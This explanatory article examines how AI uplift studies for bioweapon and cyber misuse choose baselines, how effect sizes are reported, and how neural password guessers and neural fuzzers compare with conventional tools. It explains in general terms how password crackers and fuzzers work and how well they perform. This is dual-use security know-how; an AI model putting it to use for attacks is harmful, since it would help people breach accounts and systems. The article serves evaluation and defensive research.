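# Choosing strong non-AI baselines when measuring how much AI helps attackers

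## What is AI uplift measured against?

AI uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what a person or group can achieve, compared with a stated alternative. The term comes up mostly in work on misuse, where researchers ask how much, if at all, a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) would help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They can't answer this from the model's results alone, because a would-be attacker without the model still has a search engine, free software, and perhaps a friend who studied chemistry. Uplift is what the model adds to these resources, so its measured size depends on what the researchers allow the person without AI to use.

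AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent research groups all run uplift studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running at least one. Of the 16 studies they discussed, seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker, and three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

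Companies make important decisions based on uplift results. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would uplift people with basic scientific training who tried to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, 2025). Governments also rely on this kind of evidence. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations.

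### Uplift and capability

A capability test measures how many of a set of tasks a model can complete. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, run such tests to check whether a model has abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm. In a typical result, from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023.

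How much an attacker gains from an AI model depends on what they could do without it. An attacker who already has a program that does the same tasks gains nothing. One with no program and no training may gain a lot, or may fail to get anything useful out of the model. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave the same cybersecurity challenges to people of different skill. On the easiest chain of attack steps, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Most of the study's estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, so the gap between 18 and 5 is only suggestive. But both groups had the same models and tasks, so any real difference in uplift would come from the participants.

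Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, has the same gap. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that these exercises end once the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely include what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. They want evaluators to measure how much the model increases a user's ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable".

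*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of "uplift", including one at OpenAI, where it has meant the improvement of one model version over another with no human involved. Uplift can also be zero or negative, even though the word suggests an increase.

### The alternatives in use

The weakest baseline is a person working without any help, using only what they already know. Comparing against it shows whether the AI system helps with the task at all, which is useful to know when a task is new. But it represents real attackers poorly, since almost anyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine.

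Most biology studies therefore use internet access as the baseline. Anthropic reasons that a model's knowledge should be tested against experts, but its usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative. In its own trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group, called an internet-only control, had basic internet resources, while the other had the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. This design tests whether adding the model helps a beginner do better than with the internet alone.

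For password guessing, bug finding and codebreaking, the natural baseline is a conventional tool, meaning security software that does not rely on a trained neural network. Examples include a rule-based cracker, which guesses passwords by applying hand-written changes to lists of known words and passwords, and a fuzzer, which looks for bugs by running a program on very many generated inputs. Comparing AI with such a tool shows whether AI lets an attacker do something that existing software does not. The comparison is only reliable if the researcher sets the tool up well, and a researcher who has spent a year on a neural network may have spent an afternoon on the conventional tool. A strong baseline avoids this problem because it is the best non-AI alternative the attacker in question could realistically use, run competently and with the same resources as the AI.

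In many fields, skilled people are the hardest baseline for AI to beat. Comparing AI with them tests whether it could replace an expert whom the attacker would otherwise have to recruit, pay and trust.

The last comparison is with earlier AI. A company about to release a model may want to know its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. That technology includes other capable models, some of which anyone can download. A model that gives a beginner a great deal of help can add almost no marginal risk if last year's model gave nearly as much.

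### Control conditions and baselines

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control condition and a baseline, terms that many writers use interchangeably. A control condition is the comparison group within one study, which researchers use to identify the effect of AI access. A baseline is a reference point for interpreting the size of an uplift and comparing it across studies or over time. Some of the studies discussed in their interviews limited the control group to basic internet search, while others gave it access to human experts or alternative software.

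A trial's control condition can differ from the baseline that matters to someone reading the results. Suppose a trial finds that beginners do much better with a chatbot than with a search engine. Even if the control condition is flawless and the effect is real, a security official whose adversaries employ trained staff learns little from the trial, because the official's baseline is what trained staff can do. One interviewee said, "It's always relative to something," and gave the example of studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so comparing Copilot with a bare text editor would measure something different from comparing it with the older software.

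Many researchers use "baseline" more broadly, for any reference point against which they judge an AI result, within one study or across studies and years. The broader sense is more practical because a comparison of two programs has a baseline but no control group. *Beyond Automation* (2026) has both a control group and a further baseline. The study paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a computer network to find its weaknesses) and randomly chose one person in each pair to use an LLM. Everyone had eight hours, and the people without the LLM were the control group. As a further baseline, the study had the same AI system work alone on the same network with the same testing budget. The system did not gain a foothold on any internal machine, so assisted participants who got further were not simply relaying the work of an AI system that could have done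 it alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing at least people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Evaluators also have to decide whether to fix the baseline to the tools of a past year or update it as new tools arrive. This choice matters more as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

### Three kinds of study

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce is an effect of AI access. This holds only if the control group doesn't use AI, which is getting harder to ensure.

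An automated tool comparison needs no human participants. Researchers run an AI system and a conventional program on the same targets with the same budget of guesses, computing time or money, and count how often each succeeds. These comparisons are easy to repeat, so researchers have rerun several of them over many years.

A human-performance benchmark puts the same fixed questions to a model and to people. On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than that. This compares the model with experts, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody in the comparison uses the model. A high benchmark score may not translate into uplift, as the laboratory trial described below found.

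### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Researchers express uplift in three ways, which readers often confuse. The share of attempts that succeed is *p*₁ with AI and *p*₀ in the comparison group.

Difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Ratio = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

Odds ratio = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]

The difference is the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, and it comes closest to counting harm. The 18-point result for novices in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues is an example.

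The ratio gives the proportional change, with 1 meaning no change. Vaccaro and colleagues propose it as the main measure because it has no units, so a study of accuracy can be compared with a study of speed. Anthropic has reported its weapons-planning trials as ratios: *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio can also fall below 1. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone. The ratio is 0.79 and the difference is minus 1.4 percentage points. Because so few succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to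 2.62, so the LLMs may have considerably harmed or considerably helped performance. The result is also specific to mid-2025 models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts, found that those models had often given wrong advice, and report that 2026 models do better.

The ratio is hard to interpret when few people in the comparison group succeed. A rise from 1 per cent to 6 per cent and a rise from 10 to 60 are both sixfold, and if nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This is reasonable in a large study, but in a small one a zero is weaker evidence that people can't do the task without AI. If one beginner in ten could do the task unaided, a comparison group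 of ten would still produce no successes about a third of the time.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 60 per cent has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Statisticians like it because a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes produces it directly, but people tend to misread it as a ratio of success rates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices with the internet only, but 4.16 is the odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet only and a little over 17 per cent with LLMs, which is a ratio of roughly 3.4 and a difference of 12 percentage points.

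Journalists can make the same mistake when reporting a study. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol than a group with the internet alone. Transformer's news story *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely". How accurate that is depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10 per cent of that group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean 34 per cent with AI, or 3.4 times as many, but if 40 per cent had succeeded, they would mean 76 per cent, less than twice as many. The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates agree only when success is rare, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where the odds ratio works out at 0.78.

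### One AI result, four baselines

In an invented example, attackers with an AI system succeed at 60 of 100 tasks. Comparable attackers without it succeed at 10 with no help, 30 with a search engine and 55 with well-tuned conventional tools. Human experts succeed at 62.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
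| No help | 10 | 60 | +50 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Search engine | 30 | 60 | +30 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Tuned conventional tools | 55 | 60 | +5 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Human experts | 62 | 60 | −2 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The AI result is the same in every row; only the baseline changes. Depending on the baseline, it is accurate to say that AI makes attackers six times as successful or that it does slightly worse than the people one can already hire. A government worried about untrained people with a phone should look at the 30, while a bank whose attackers have run good cracking software for years should look at the 5.

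Published uplift figures can also vary with the baseline. Zhang and colleagues gave novices LLMs, and those novices scored 28 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory troubleshooting questions. Novices with the internet scored 5 per cent and experts without AI scored 22 per cent, so the gain is 23 percentage points measured against the novices or about 5 measured against the experts.

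Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning a study around the smallest effect that would worry a safety team, and give as an example a success rate five times the baseline. Success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so no model, however dangerous, can reach that threshold if the baseline is above 20 per cent. A team that sets such a threshold therefore also limits how strong the baseline can be, perhaps without noticing.

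Sample size also matters. If each task counts as an independent attempt, chance alone moves the difference between two rates near 60 per cent by about 7 tasks in 100, which is more than either the plus 5 or the minus 2. By the usual conventions (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting the gain over a search engine would take about 40 tasks on each side, and detecting the gain over tuned tools would take about 1,500.

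## Did AI password guessers beat conventional crackers?

Researchers can test password guessers on millions of real passwords that criminals have stolen and published, so sample size is rarely a problem. The results have been hard to interpret mainly because of the tools researchers compared the AI with and the number of guesses they allowed each side.

Websites usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who steals a database of hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. No login page limits the number of tries, so the limit is computing time, which depends heavily on the type of hash. According to *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015), attackers can make 100 trillion guesses within hours against a fast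 hash, while newer hashes are deliberately slow. Most researchers in this field are trying to help defenders, who need to know how long a password would take to guess.

### How the programs guess

*On Deep Learning in Password Guessing, a Survey* (2022) divides password guessers into rule-based, probability-based and deep-learning programs. The best-known rule-based crackers are Hashcat and John the Ripper, both free. Typical rules add digits to an entry in a word list or replace a letter with a similar-looking symbol. Writing good rules takes expertise, and the program can guess only the passwords its rules can produce.

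A statistical guesser learns from leaked passwords which patterns are common and tries likely ones early. A Markov model predicts each character from the few before it. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) learns whole structures. From "monkey99", it would learn the pattern of six letters followed by two digits and add 99 to its stock of two-digit endings. Neither needs a neural network, so both count as conventional tools, although some papers class them as machine learning.

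Neural guessers also learn from leaked passwords. Many of them build a password one character at a time, and the probability of the whole password is the product of the steps:

P(c₁c₂…cₙ) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | c₁…cₙ₋₁)

A Markov model predicts each character from only the few before it, while a neural network can use all the preceding characters. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) introduced a neural guesser of this type. PassGAN, which came a year later and became much more famous, is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake passwords and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, until the fakes become hard to spot. PassGAN draws its guesses at random rather than ranking them by probability, so it often repeats popular passwords.

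Researchers score these programs by match rate, the share of the test passwords that appear among a program's first *N* guesses. The choice of *N* can change which program scores highest. Parish, Cushing and colleagues (2020), in *Password Guessers Under a Microscope*, compared six guessers, one of which guessed the passwords in its training list, starting with the most common. At one million guesses, this list matched 23.2 per cent of passwords on average, a PCFG 23.6 per cent and a neural network 17.7 per cent. At 300 million guesses, the neural network matched 40.8 per cent and the PCFG 47.4 per cent. In a separate test, with more training data and two billion guesses, the neural network came first with 63.1 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for the PCFG.

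Two guessers can also take very different amounts of time to produce the same number of guesses. The neural network took almost 20 hours to generate 300 million guesses, and the PCFG took 31 minutes. This difference hardly matters against a slow hash, because testing the guesses takes most of the time. But if the hash is fast, an attacker could use those 20 hours to try nearly 40 times as many PCFG guesses.

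### PassGAN and its two sets of figures

In *PassGAN* (2017), Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues trained their network on passwords from RockYou, a gaming site whose 32.6 million passwords had leaked in plain text. They kept passwords of up to ten characters, used 80 per cent for training and held back the rest, about 5.9 million, as a test set. Their second test set was 43 million distinct passwords from LinkedIn. LinkedIn's passwords had leaked as hashes, so this set contains only those that somebody had already cracked, presumably with tools like Hashcat and John the Ripper. Hitaj and colleagues point out that this gives the conventional tools an advantage.

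In the first version of the PassGAN paper, from September 2017, PassGAN matched fewer passwords than Hashcat. Its ten billion guesses, of which only 529 million were distinct, matched 46.9 per cent of the RockYou test passwords and 11.5 per cent of the LinkedIn ones. Hashcat, using a standard set of rules, matched 76.8 and 22.9 per cent with 441 million distinct guesses. After the same number of distinct guesses, PassGAN had matched 40.1 and 9.7 per cent.

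PassGAN beat John the Ripper by roughly two to one. But John the Ripper had generated about 60 billion guesses, and the researchers randomly drew 529 million of them so that both programs had the same number of distinct guesses. This discarded the order in which John the Ripper would have tried them, and an attacker limited to 529 million guesses would not pick them at random.

PassGAN became famous for a claim about combining it with Hashcat. Hitaj and colleagues counted the passwords Hashcat found on its own, then added those that only PassGAN found. They left out any password already in the training data, which is reasonable because an attacker could try those directly.

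| Version of the paper | Test set | Found by Hashcat alone | Added by PassGAN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | RockYou | 630,067 | 115,613 | 18% |
| 2017 | LinkedIn | 7,174,986 | 1,772,524 | 25% |
| Later | RockYou | 630,068 | 320,365 | 51% |
| Later | LinkedIn | 7,174,990 | 5,262,427 | 73% |

The often-repeated figure of 51 to 73 per cent more passwords comes from the later version. Hashcat's totals are nearly the same in both versions, so the increase over the earlier figure came entirely from PassGAN. In the later version, Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that PassGAN had to generate more guesses than the other tools to match as many passwords.

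The percentages are also relative to the number of passwords Hashcat found, not to the total number of eligible passwords. On RockYou, 51 per cent more matches raised the share of eligible passwords cracked from about 32 per cent to about 48 per cent. On LinkedIn, 73 per cent more matches raised it from about 18 per cent to about 31 per cent. These are still large gains, but PassGAN cracked only about a sixth of the LinkedIn passwords that Hashcat had missed, whereas a reader who sees "73 per cent" may think it cracked most of them.

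The 2017 conclusion is even easier to misread because it puts a match rate of more than 78 per cent on RockYou next to an increase of about 18 per cent. Hashcat alone had already matched 76.8 per cent, so PassGAN added two percentage points on that measure. The 18 per cent increase applies only to passwords that were not in the training data.

### The critics and the press

The first informed criticism of the PassGAN paper came within weeks, on 26 September 2017, when password researcher Matt Weir wrote about it on the mailing list for users of John the Ripper. He called the research interesting but the results "very poor", and judged the older network by Melicher and colleagues to be "much, much more effective". He based this on the two papers, since he knew of no public PassGAN code he could run. He also objected that the paper had tested John the Ripper with an unusual set of rules instead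 of the default. His main complaint was that the paper had compared Hashcat plus PassGAN only with Hashcat alone, and never with Hashcat plus another conventional attack.

Weir helped invent the PCFG guesser in 2009, so he was not a neutral party. He was also writing about the first version, so "very poor" may not apply to the later figures. His complaint about the missing comparison still applies, because the 51 and 73 per cent are also gains over Hashcat alone.

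In *Baselining PassGAN* (2020), Aaron Jones, a penetration tester at Coalfire, tried PassGAN on about 208,000 hashes of real users' passwords. He compared it with six word lists and three statistical guessers, each followed by the same set of Hashcat rules, and found it "a bit of a letdown". Training PassGAN took 10 to 12 hours and generating guesses sometimes took as long, while a word list with rules cracked far more passwords in 20 minutes. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) did best among the trainable tools.

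This was a practitioner's trial, and Jones admits its weaknesses. He had to assemble his own version of PassGAN because the paper came without code, he ran every tool on its default settings, and he recorded running times only roughly. He suspected that PassGAN might do better against a single organisation, after a first round of cracking had revealed its users' habits. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the best PassGAN could do, but better evidence about what an ordinary attacker in 2020 would have got from it, since an attacker would also have had to rebuild the code.

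The claim reached a much wider public in 2023, when the company Home Security Heroes ran PassGAN on a large set of leaked passwords. ExtremeTech's *AI Can Now Crack Most Passwords in Less Than a Minute* (2023) is typical of the coverage. The headline gives no comparison, so readers could easily assume that passwords were safe from a one-minute attack before AI.

Dan Goodin, the security editor of the technology site Ars Technica, replied that PassGAN was "mostly hype". As Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds* relates, his argument was that it cracked passwords no faster than programs without AI. He relied on Jeremi Gosney, a senior engineer at Yahoo, who told him that conventional tools could get similar results, according to IBTimes UK's *PassGAN AI can crack passwords in seconds, should we panic?*

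Goodin's point follows from the fact that a computer hashes and checks a guess at the same speed whether a rule or a neural network proposed it. The "less than a minute" figure therefore depends largely on the hash and the hardware. To learn what the AI contributed, one would have to count how many of the same passwords a conventional cracker could crack in a minute on the same machine.

### The missing control

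Weir's complaint applies to any study that adds AI to an existing tool. Two different programs will nearly always crack more passwords than one alone, because each makes guesses that the other doesn't. A study that compares "tool plus AI" with "tool alone" therefore combines the benefit of the AI with the benefits of adding any second program and making more guesses. In PassGAN's first version, the combined attack used 948 million distinct guesses, while Hashcat alone used 441 million.

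An invented example separates the effects. An attacker has 100 passwords to crack.

| Set-up (invented figures) | Passwords cracked | Gain over the tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 50 | – |
| Tool + second conventional tool | 66 | +16 |
| Tool + AI | 70 | +20 |

A headline could truthfully say that AI cracks 40 per cent more passwords, but the middle row shows that most of that gain is available without AI. An attacker who can add only one program gets 4 more passwords by choosing the AI over the second tool.

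Serious attackers can already run both tools, and they want to know how much the AI adds to the pair. These figures don't show that, because the 16 new passwords the second tool found may overlap with the 20 the AI found. If all 16 are among the 20, the three programs together crack 70, and the AI has added 4 to the 66. If there is no overlap, they crack 86, and the AI has added 20. Only a fourth run with all three programs would show the actual gain. The runs should also have the same total number of guesses, or some of the gain will come from guessing more.

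Parish and colleagues did something close to this fourth run on LinkedIn passwords. They began with the program that guesses the passwords in its training list, then added conventional guessers one by one, each with two billion guesses. Adding a second statistical guesser raised the match rate by 7.6 percentage points, adding a third raised it by another 3.4, and then adding a neural network raised it by 2.0.

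Run alone, the same neural network had scored higher than any other program. It added only 2 points to the combination because the others had already found most of what it could find. Any program added last, including a PCFG, would look less useful for the same reason. But for an attacker who already runs several conventional tools, the gain from adding AI last is the relevant measure. The 2 points are also a generous estimate of the AI's contribution, since adding the network also added two billion guesses.

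Researchers had good reason to use more than one conventional tool even before PassGAN. Ur and colleagues hired a password-recovery company to attack a varied set of 13,345 passwords and compared its results with those of four automated approaches. The professionals, who rewrote their rules as they went, beat each automated approach used alone, though often only after billions or trillions of guesses. The automated tools made passwords look much safer than they were when run in their default configurations. But when the researchers configured several tools carefully and counted a password as cracked as soon as any of them guessed it, the combined results came close to the professionals'.

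Careful configuration also changed the ranking of the tools. Earlier studies had found that Markov models did much better than PCFGs, and PCFGs much better than John the Ripper. Ur and colleagues found that the best configurations of John the Ripper and Hashcat were often about as good as the statistical methods and sometimes better. Some of the apparent improvement of newer guessers over older ones had come from configuring the older ones poorly.

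### Six neural models on eight leaks

The broadest comparison so far is by Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025), in *MAYA*. They argue that earlier papers can't be compared because each used different data, limits on password length and numbers of guesses. So they rebuilt six neural guessers and ran them under the same conditions on eight leaks of 376,000 to 61 million passwords, from English, Russian, Chinese and Italian services, among others. The work took more than 15,000 hours of computing. Three of the four researchers had helped to create one of the six models, PassFlow, which finished well behind the leaders.

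Later results supported Weir's 2017 judgement. At 500 million guesses, the network by Melicher and colleagues matched 60.5 per cent of the RockYou test passwords. PassGPT, a 2023 guesser with the same design as the early language model GPT-2, matched 48.9 per cent, and PassGAN matched 12.4 per cent, the lowest of the six guessers. On the LinkedIn passwords, the three matched 36.4, 28.6 and 4.0 per cent. PassGAN, the program in the 2023 headlines, was therefore much weaker than a neural guesser that predated it.

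Corrias and colleagues also ran Hashcat, John the Ripper, a PCFG and a Markov model. On the two smallest leaks, from the dating site Ashley Madison and the Italian email service Libero, Hashcat beat every neural model except the one by Melicher and colleagues. Hashcat fell behind on larger leaks, and its average over all eight leaks was worse than those of the four best learned methods. John the Ripper did even worse than Hashcat.

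Corrias and colleagues count the PCFG and the Markov model as learned methods, although neither contains a neural network and both were available before PassGAN. On the two hardest leaks, the PCFG finished only a few percentage points behind the best neural model. On the others, it nearly kept pace during the early guesses and then levelled off. The best neural guesser therefore has a much smaller lead over the PCFG than over Hashcat.

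Corrias and colleagues themselves give a reason why Hashcat's score may also be too low. In their set-up, Hashcat applied all its rules to one word before moving on to the next, and they stopped counting at a fixed number of guesses, so a longer word list could leave a larger share of its words untried. To use invented numbers, with 1,000 rules and a limit of 500 million guesses, Hashcat would get through 500,000 words, which is only 5 per cent of a list of ten million. Learned guessers don't have this problem, although more training data doesn't always help them either. On LinkedIn, the network by Melicher and colleagues matched 41 per cent after training on ten million passwords and 35 per cent after training on 20 million.

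This explanation fits the results, where Hashcat did well on small leaks and poorly on large ones. Corrias and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and did not rerun Hashcat in a different order, so nobody knows how much of the gap it explains. John the Ripper had a similar handicap because its rules were in no particular order. The researchers therefore sampled its guesses at random, much as Hitaj and colleagues had done eight years earlier. A person limited to 500 million guesses would try the promising ones first, and a strong baseline should do the same.

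### A newer model with fewer rivals

*PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, September 2026) tests a stronger AI model than PassGAN, but uses fewer baselines than *MAYA*. The researchers took GPT-2, which was already trained on ordinary web text, and trained it further on RockYou passwords. They reasoned that people build passwords out of language, so a model already trained on language should have an advantage. This seems to have worked. Their model matched 22.5 per cent of the test passwords at 100 million guesses, compared with 19.4 per cent for PassGPT, which was trained only on passwords. But the new model was also larger and trained for longer, and the researchers say they can't tell how much each change contributed.

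| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100 thousand | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

Hashcat was slightly ahead of PassGPT+ up to 100,000 guesses and behind it from one million. The paper gives no Hashcat figure for 100 million guesses, where it reports its headline result. Hashcat can produce that many, since it made 441 million distinct guesses for the first PassGAN paper and matched 32 per cent of the eligible RockYou passwords with them. That result came from a different test set and more than four times as many guesses, so it doesn't show that Hashcat would have won at 100 million, but it does show that Hashcat could have done respectably.

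The Hashcat figures that the paper does report probably understate what Hashcat can do. Anand and colleagues sampled passwords from its output, and the match rate rose almost in proportion to the number of guesses, nearly tenfold from 10,000 to 100,000, as it would for a random sample. A cracker that tried its most promising guesses first would find more matches early, and its match rate would then rise more slowly.

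The paper also leaves out PCFGs, Markov models and the network by Melicher and colleagues, so it lacks both the strongest conventional guesser and the strongest neural one in *MAYA*. It takes its PassGAN figures from PassGAN's own paper, which split the RockYou passwords differently. Anand and colleagues tested robustness on a newer collection of passwords, leaked in 2020, but reported a score only for PassGPT+, 17.7 per cent at 100 million guesses. The paper is good evidence that PassGPT+ improves on PassGPT, but it doesn't show whether an attacker with a well-run PCFG would gain anything by switching to PassGPT+.

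### When the AI is the weak side

A comparison can also be unfair to the AI. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to guess the passwords of 20,000 invented people. For each person, a model had ten guesses and a profile with details such as a name, a birth date and hobbies. The best model guessed correctly for 1.34 per cent of the profiles, while the conventional methods succeeded for between 17 and 31 per cent. Rehman and colleagues conclude that current language models are no substitute for conventional tools unless they are first trained on passwords.

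The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. All three models were small, free to download and far from the best available in 2025. None had been trained on leaked passwords, while the conventional methods had been designed around how people choose passwords. The invented profiles may have helped those methods further. The paper doesn't explain how the 20,000 passwords were created, and if a program assembled them from names and dates, a guesser that does the same would have an advantage.

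The paper is also inconsistent. The rule-based method scores 21.9 per cent in the table and 33.07 per cent in the text. The table includes a Markov model and a PCFG among the five conventional methods, but the text lists five methods without either. The conclusion names the wrong model, which scored 0.57 per cent, as the best of the three. The gap between the two sides is too wide for these errors to reverse it, but its exact size is unreliable.

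Size alone doesn't explain why the language models did so badly. PassGPT+ has 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), about a tenth as many as the best of these three, yet it outscored Hashcat at ten million guesses. It had trained on 9.5 million passwords and could make far more than ten guesses. The tasks differ, since PassGPT+ attacks a whole database and knows nothing about the users, but a study that gives a language model neither password training nor a large number of guesses provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could get from one.

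## Did AI bug finders beat conventional security tools?

Researchers who test password guessers know exactly how many passwords there are to find, but those who test bug finders rarely know how many bugs a program contains. Some therefore use old versions of programs whose bugs have since become public, or plant bugs of their own. Others measure how much of the program a tool runs, because a tool can't trigger a bug in code it never reaches. Others search current software and count the new bugs. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

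### What the tools do

A fuzzer usually makes its inputs by changing a few samples at random. Most modern fuzzers also track which parts of the program run, and keep any input that reaches new code to change further. AFL, a free fuzzer from 2013, made this method popular, and AFL++ is its actively developed successor. A fuzzer reports crashes it has triggered, so it raises few false alarms. But it needs a harness, a small piece of code that feeds inputs to the part of the program under test, and it misses any bug that doesn't cause a visible failure.

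A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate bugs, such as a function that reserves memory and never releases it. It can check code that no test reaches, but it often flags safe code. CodeQL and Semgrep are widely used examples.

A vulnerability scanner examines a running system, such as a website, by checking for software versions with known flaws or sending probes for common mistakes. It isn't designed to find new flaws in unfamiliar source code.

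In a fair comparison, researchers run each tool on the same version of the program, with the same sample inputs, information, time and computing power. They also count results the same way for every tool, and they repeat the comparison because fuzzers rely on chance and one run can be lucky. The time and hardware needed to train a neural fuzzer count toward its budget.

### The NEUZZ result

*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented a neural fuzzer that seemed to beat conventional ones easily. It was designed to replace some of the random changes a fuzzer makes to a program's input with informed ones. Random changes are inefficient because most make no difference to what the program does, while a few send it down a completely different path. Nothing indicates that an input is close to triggering a new path until the program takes it.

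NEUZZ trains a small neural network to imitate the program. The network takes the bytes of an input and predicts which edges the program will follow, an edge being a jump from one block of code to another. For each edge *i*, it produces a number *f*ᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1. Unlike the real program, the network changes smoothly as the input changes, so NEUZZ can calculate its gradient:

Gᵢ = ∂fᵢ(x) / ∂x

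The gradient shows how strongly each input byte affects the prediction for edge *i*. NEUZZ changes the bytes with the largest gradients, runs the real program on the new inputs, and retrains the network on those that reached new code.

Dongdong She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ beat ten leading fuzzers on ten real programs. In 24-hour runs, it reached three times as many new edges as any rival they tested, and it found 60 bugs, compared with 29 for the runner-up, AFL.

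The paper supports a narrower claim. The count of 60 bugs compares NEUZZ with only five of its ten rivals. For three of the others, She and colleagues relied on published scores on a set of planted bugs, because the tools were not open source or couldn't handle the test programs. They compared a fourth only on programs from a hacking contest, and a fifth, which also used a neural network, in a separate test. Five of the ten test programs came from one package, GNU Binutils, and those five contained 59 of the 60 bugs. She and colleagues also chose some of NEUZZ's settings based on what worked best on four of the ten test programs.

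"Three times" refers only to the edges a fuzzer added beyond those covered by a shared starting set, which AFL had produced in an hour. For readelf, one of the ten programs, this set already covered 4,490 edges. If a rival had then added 500 edges and NEUZZ 1,500 (invented figures), NEUZZ would have had three times the new coverage but only 20 per cent more in total. New coverage is a reasonable measure, but as with PassGAN's 73 per cent, readers need to know what the figure is relative to.

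### The re-test and the reply

Five years later, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested NEUZZ and its successors on 23 programs, using more than 11 years of CPU time and 5.5 years of GPU time. They concluded that the original performance claims did not hold. Their improved version, Neuzz++, did better than the original, but conventional fuzzers still beat the neural ones almost every time.

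Nicolae and colleagues blamed limits in the idea itself, the software and the earlier experiments. The idea is limited because the network learns only from edges that some input has already reached, so it has no examples of the undiscovered code that a fuzzer is meant to find. It also sees few examples of rare edges and predicts them poorly, which a high overall accuracy can hide. She and colleagues reported that their network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but if a typical input followed 5 per cent of the edges, a network that always predicted "no" would be right just as often.

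The original code was hard to run on new programs and relied on components that had become outdated. The earlier experiments had not tested the neural fuzzers against the best conventional fuzzers in their best configurations.

To prevent a repeat, Nicolae and colleagues proposed six guidelines for testing machine-learning fuzzers:

- Test each new component separately, including how well the model does its own task.
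- Compare with the best current fuzzers, configured to perform well.
- Measure every fuzzer's coverage in the same way.
- Run each test about 30 times, since neural fuzzers can vary more from run to run than conventional ones.
- Record the settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the work.
- Release software that other people can run on other programs.

They also released a shared testing platform, MLFuzz. The second guideline is to use a strong baseline. Following the first would show whether the neural network contributed anything, because if a fuzzer does equally well with its network switched off, its success isn't evidence that the AI helped.

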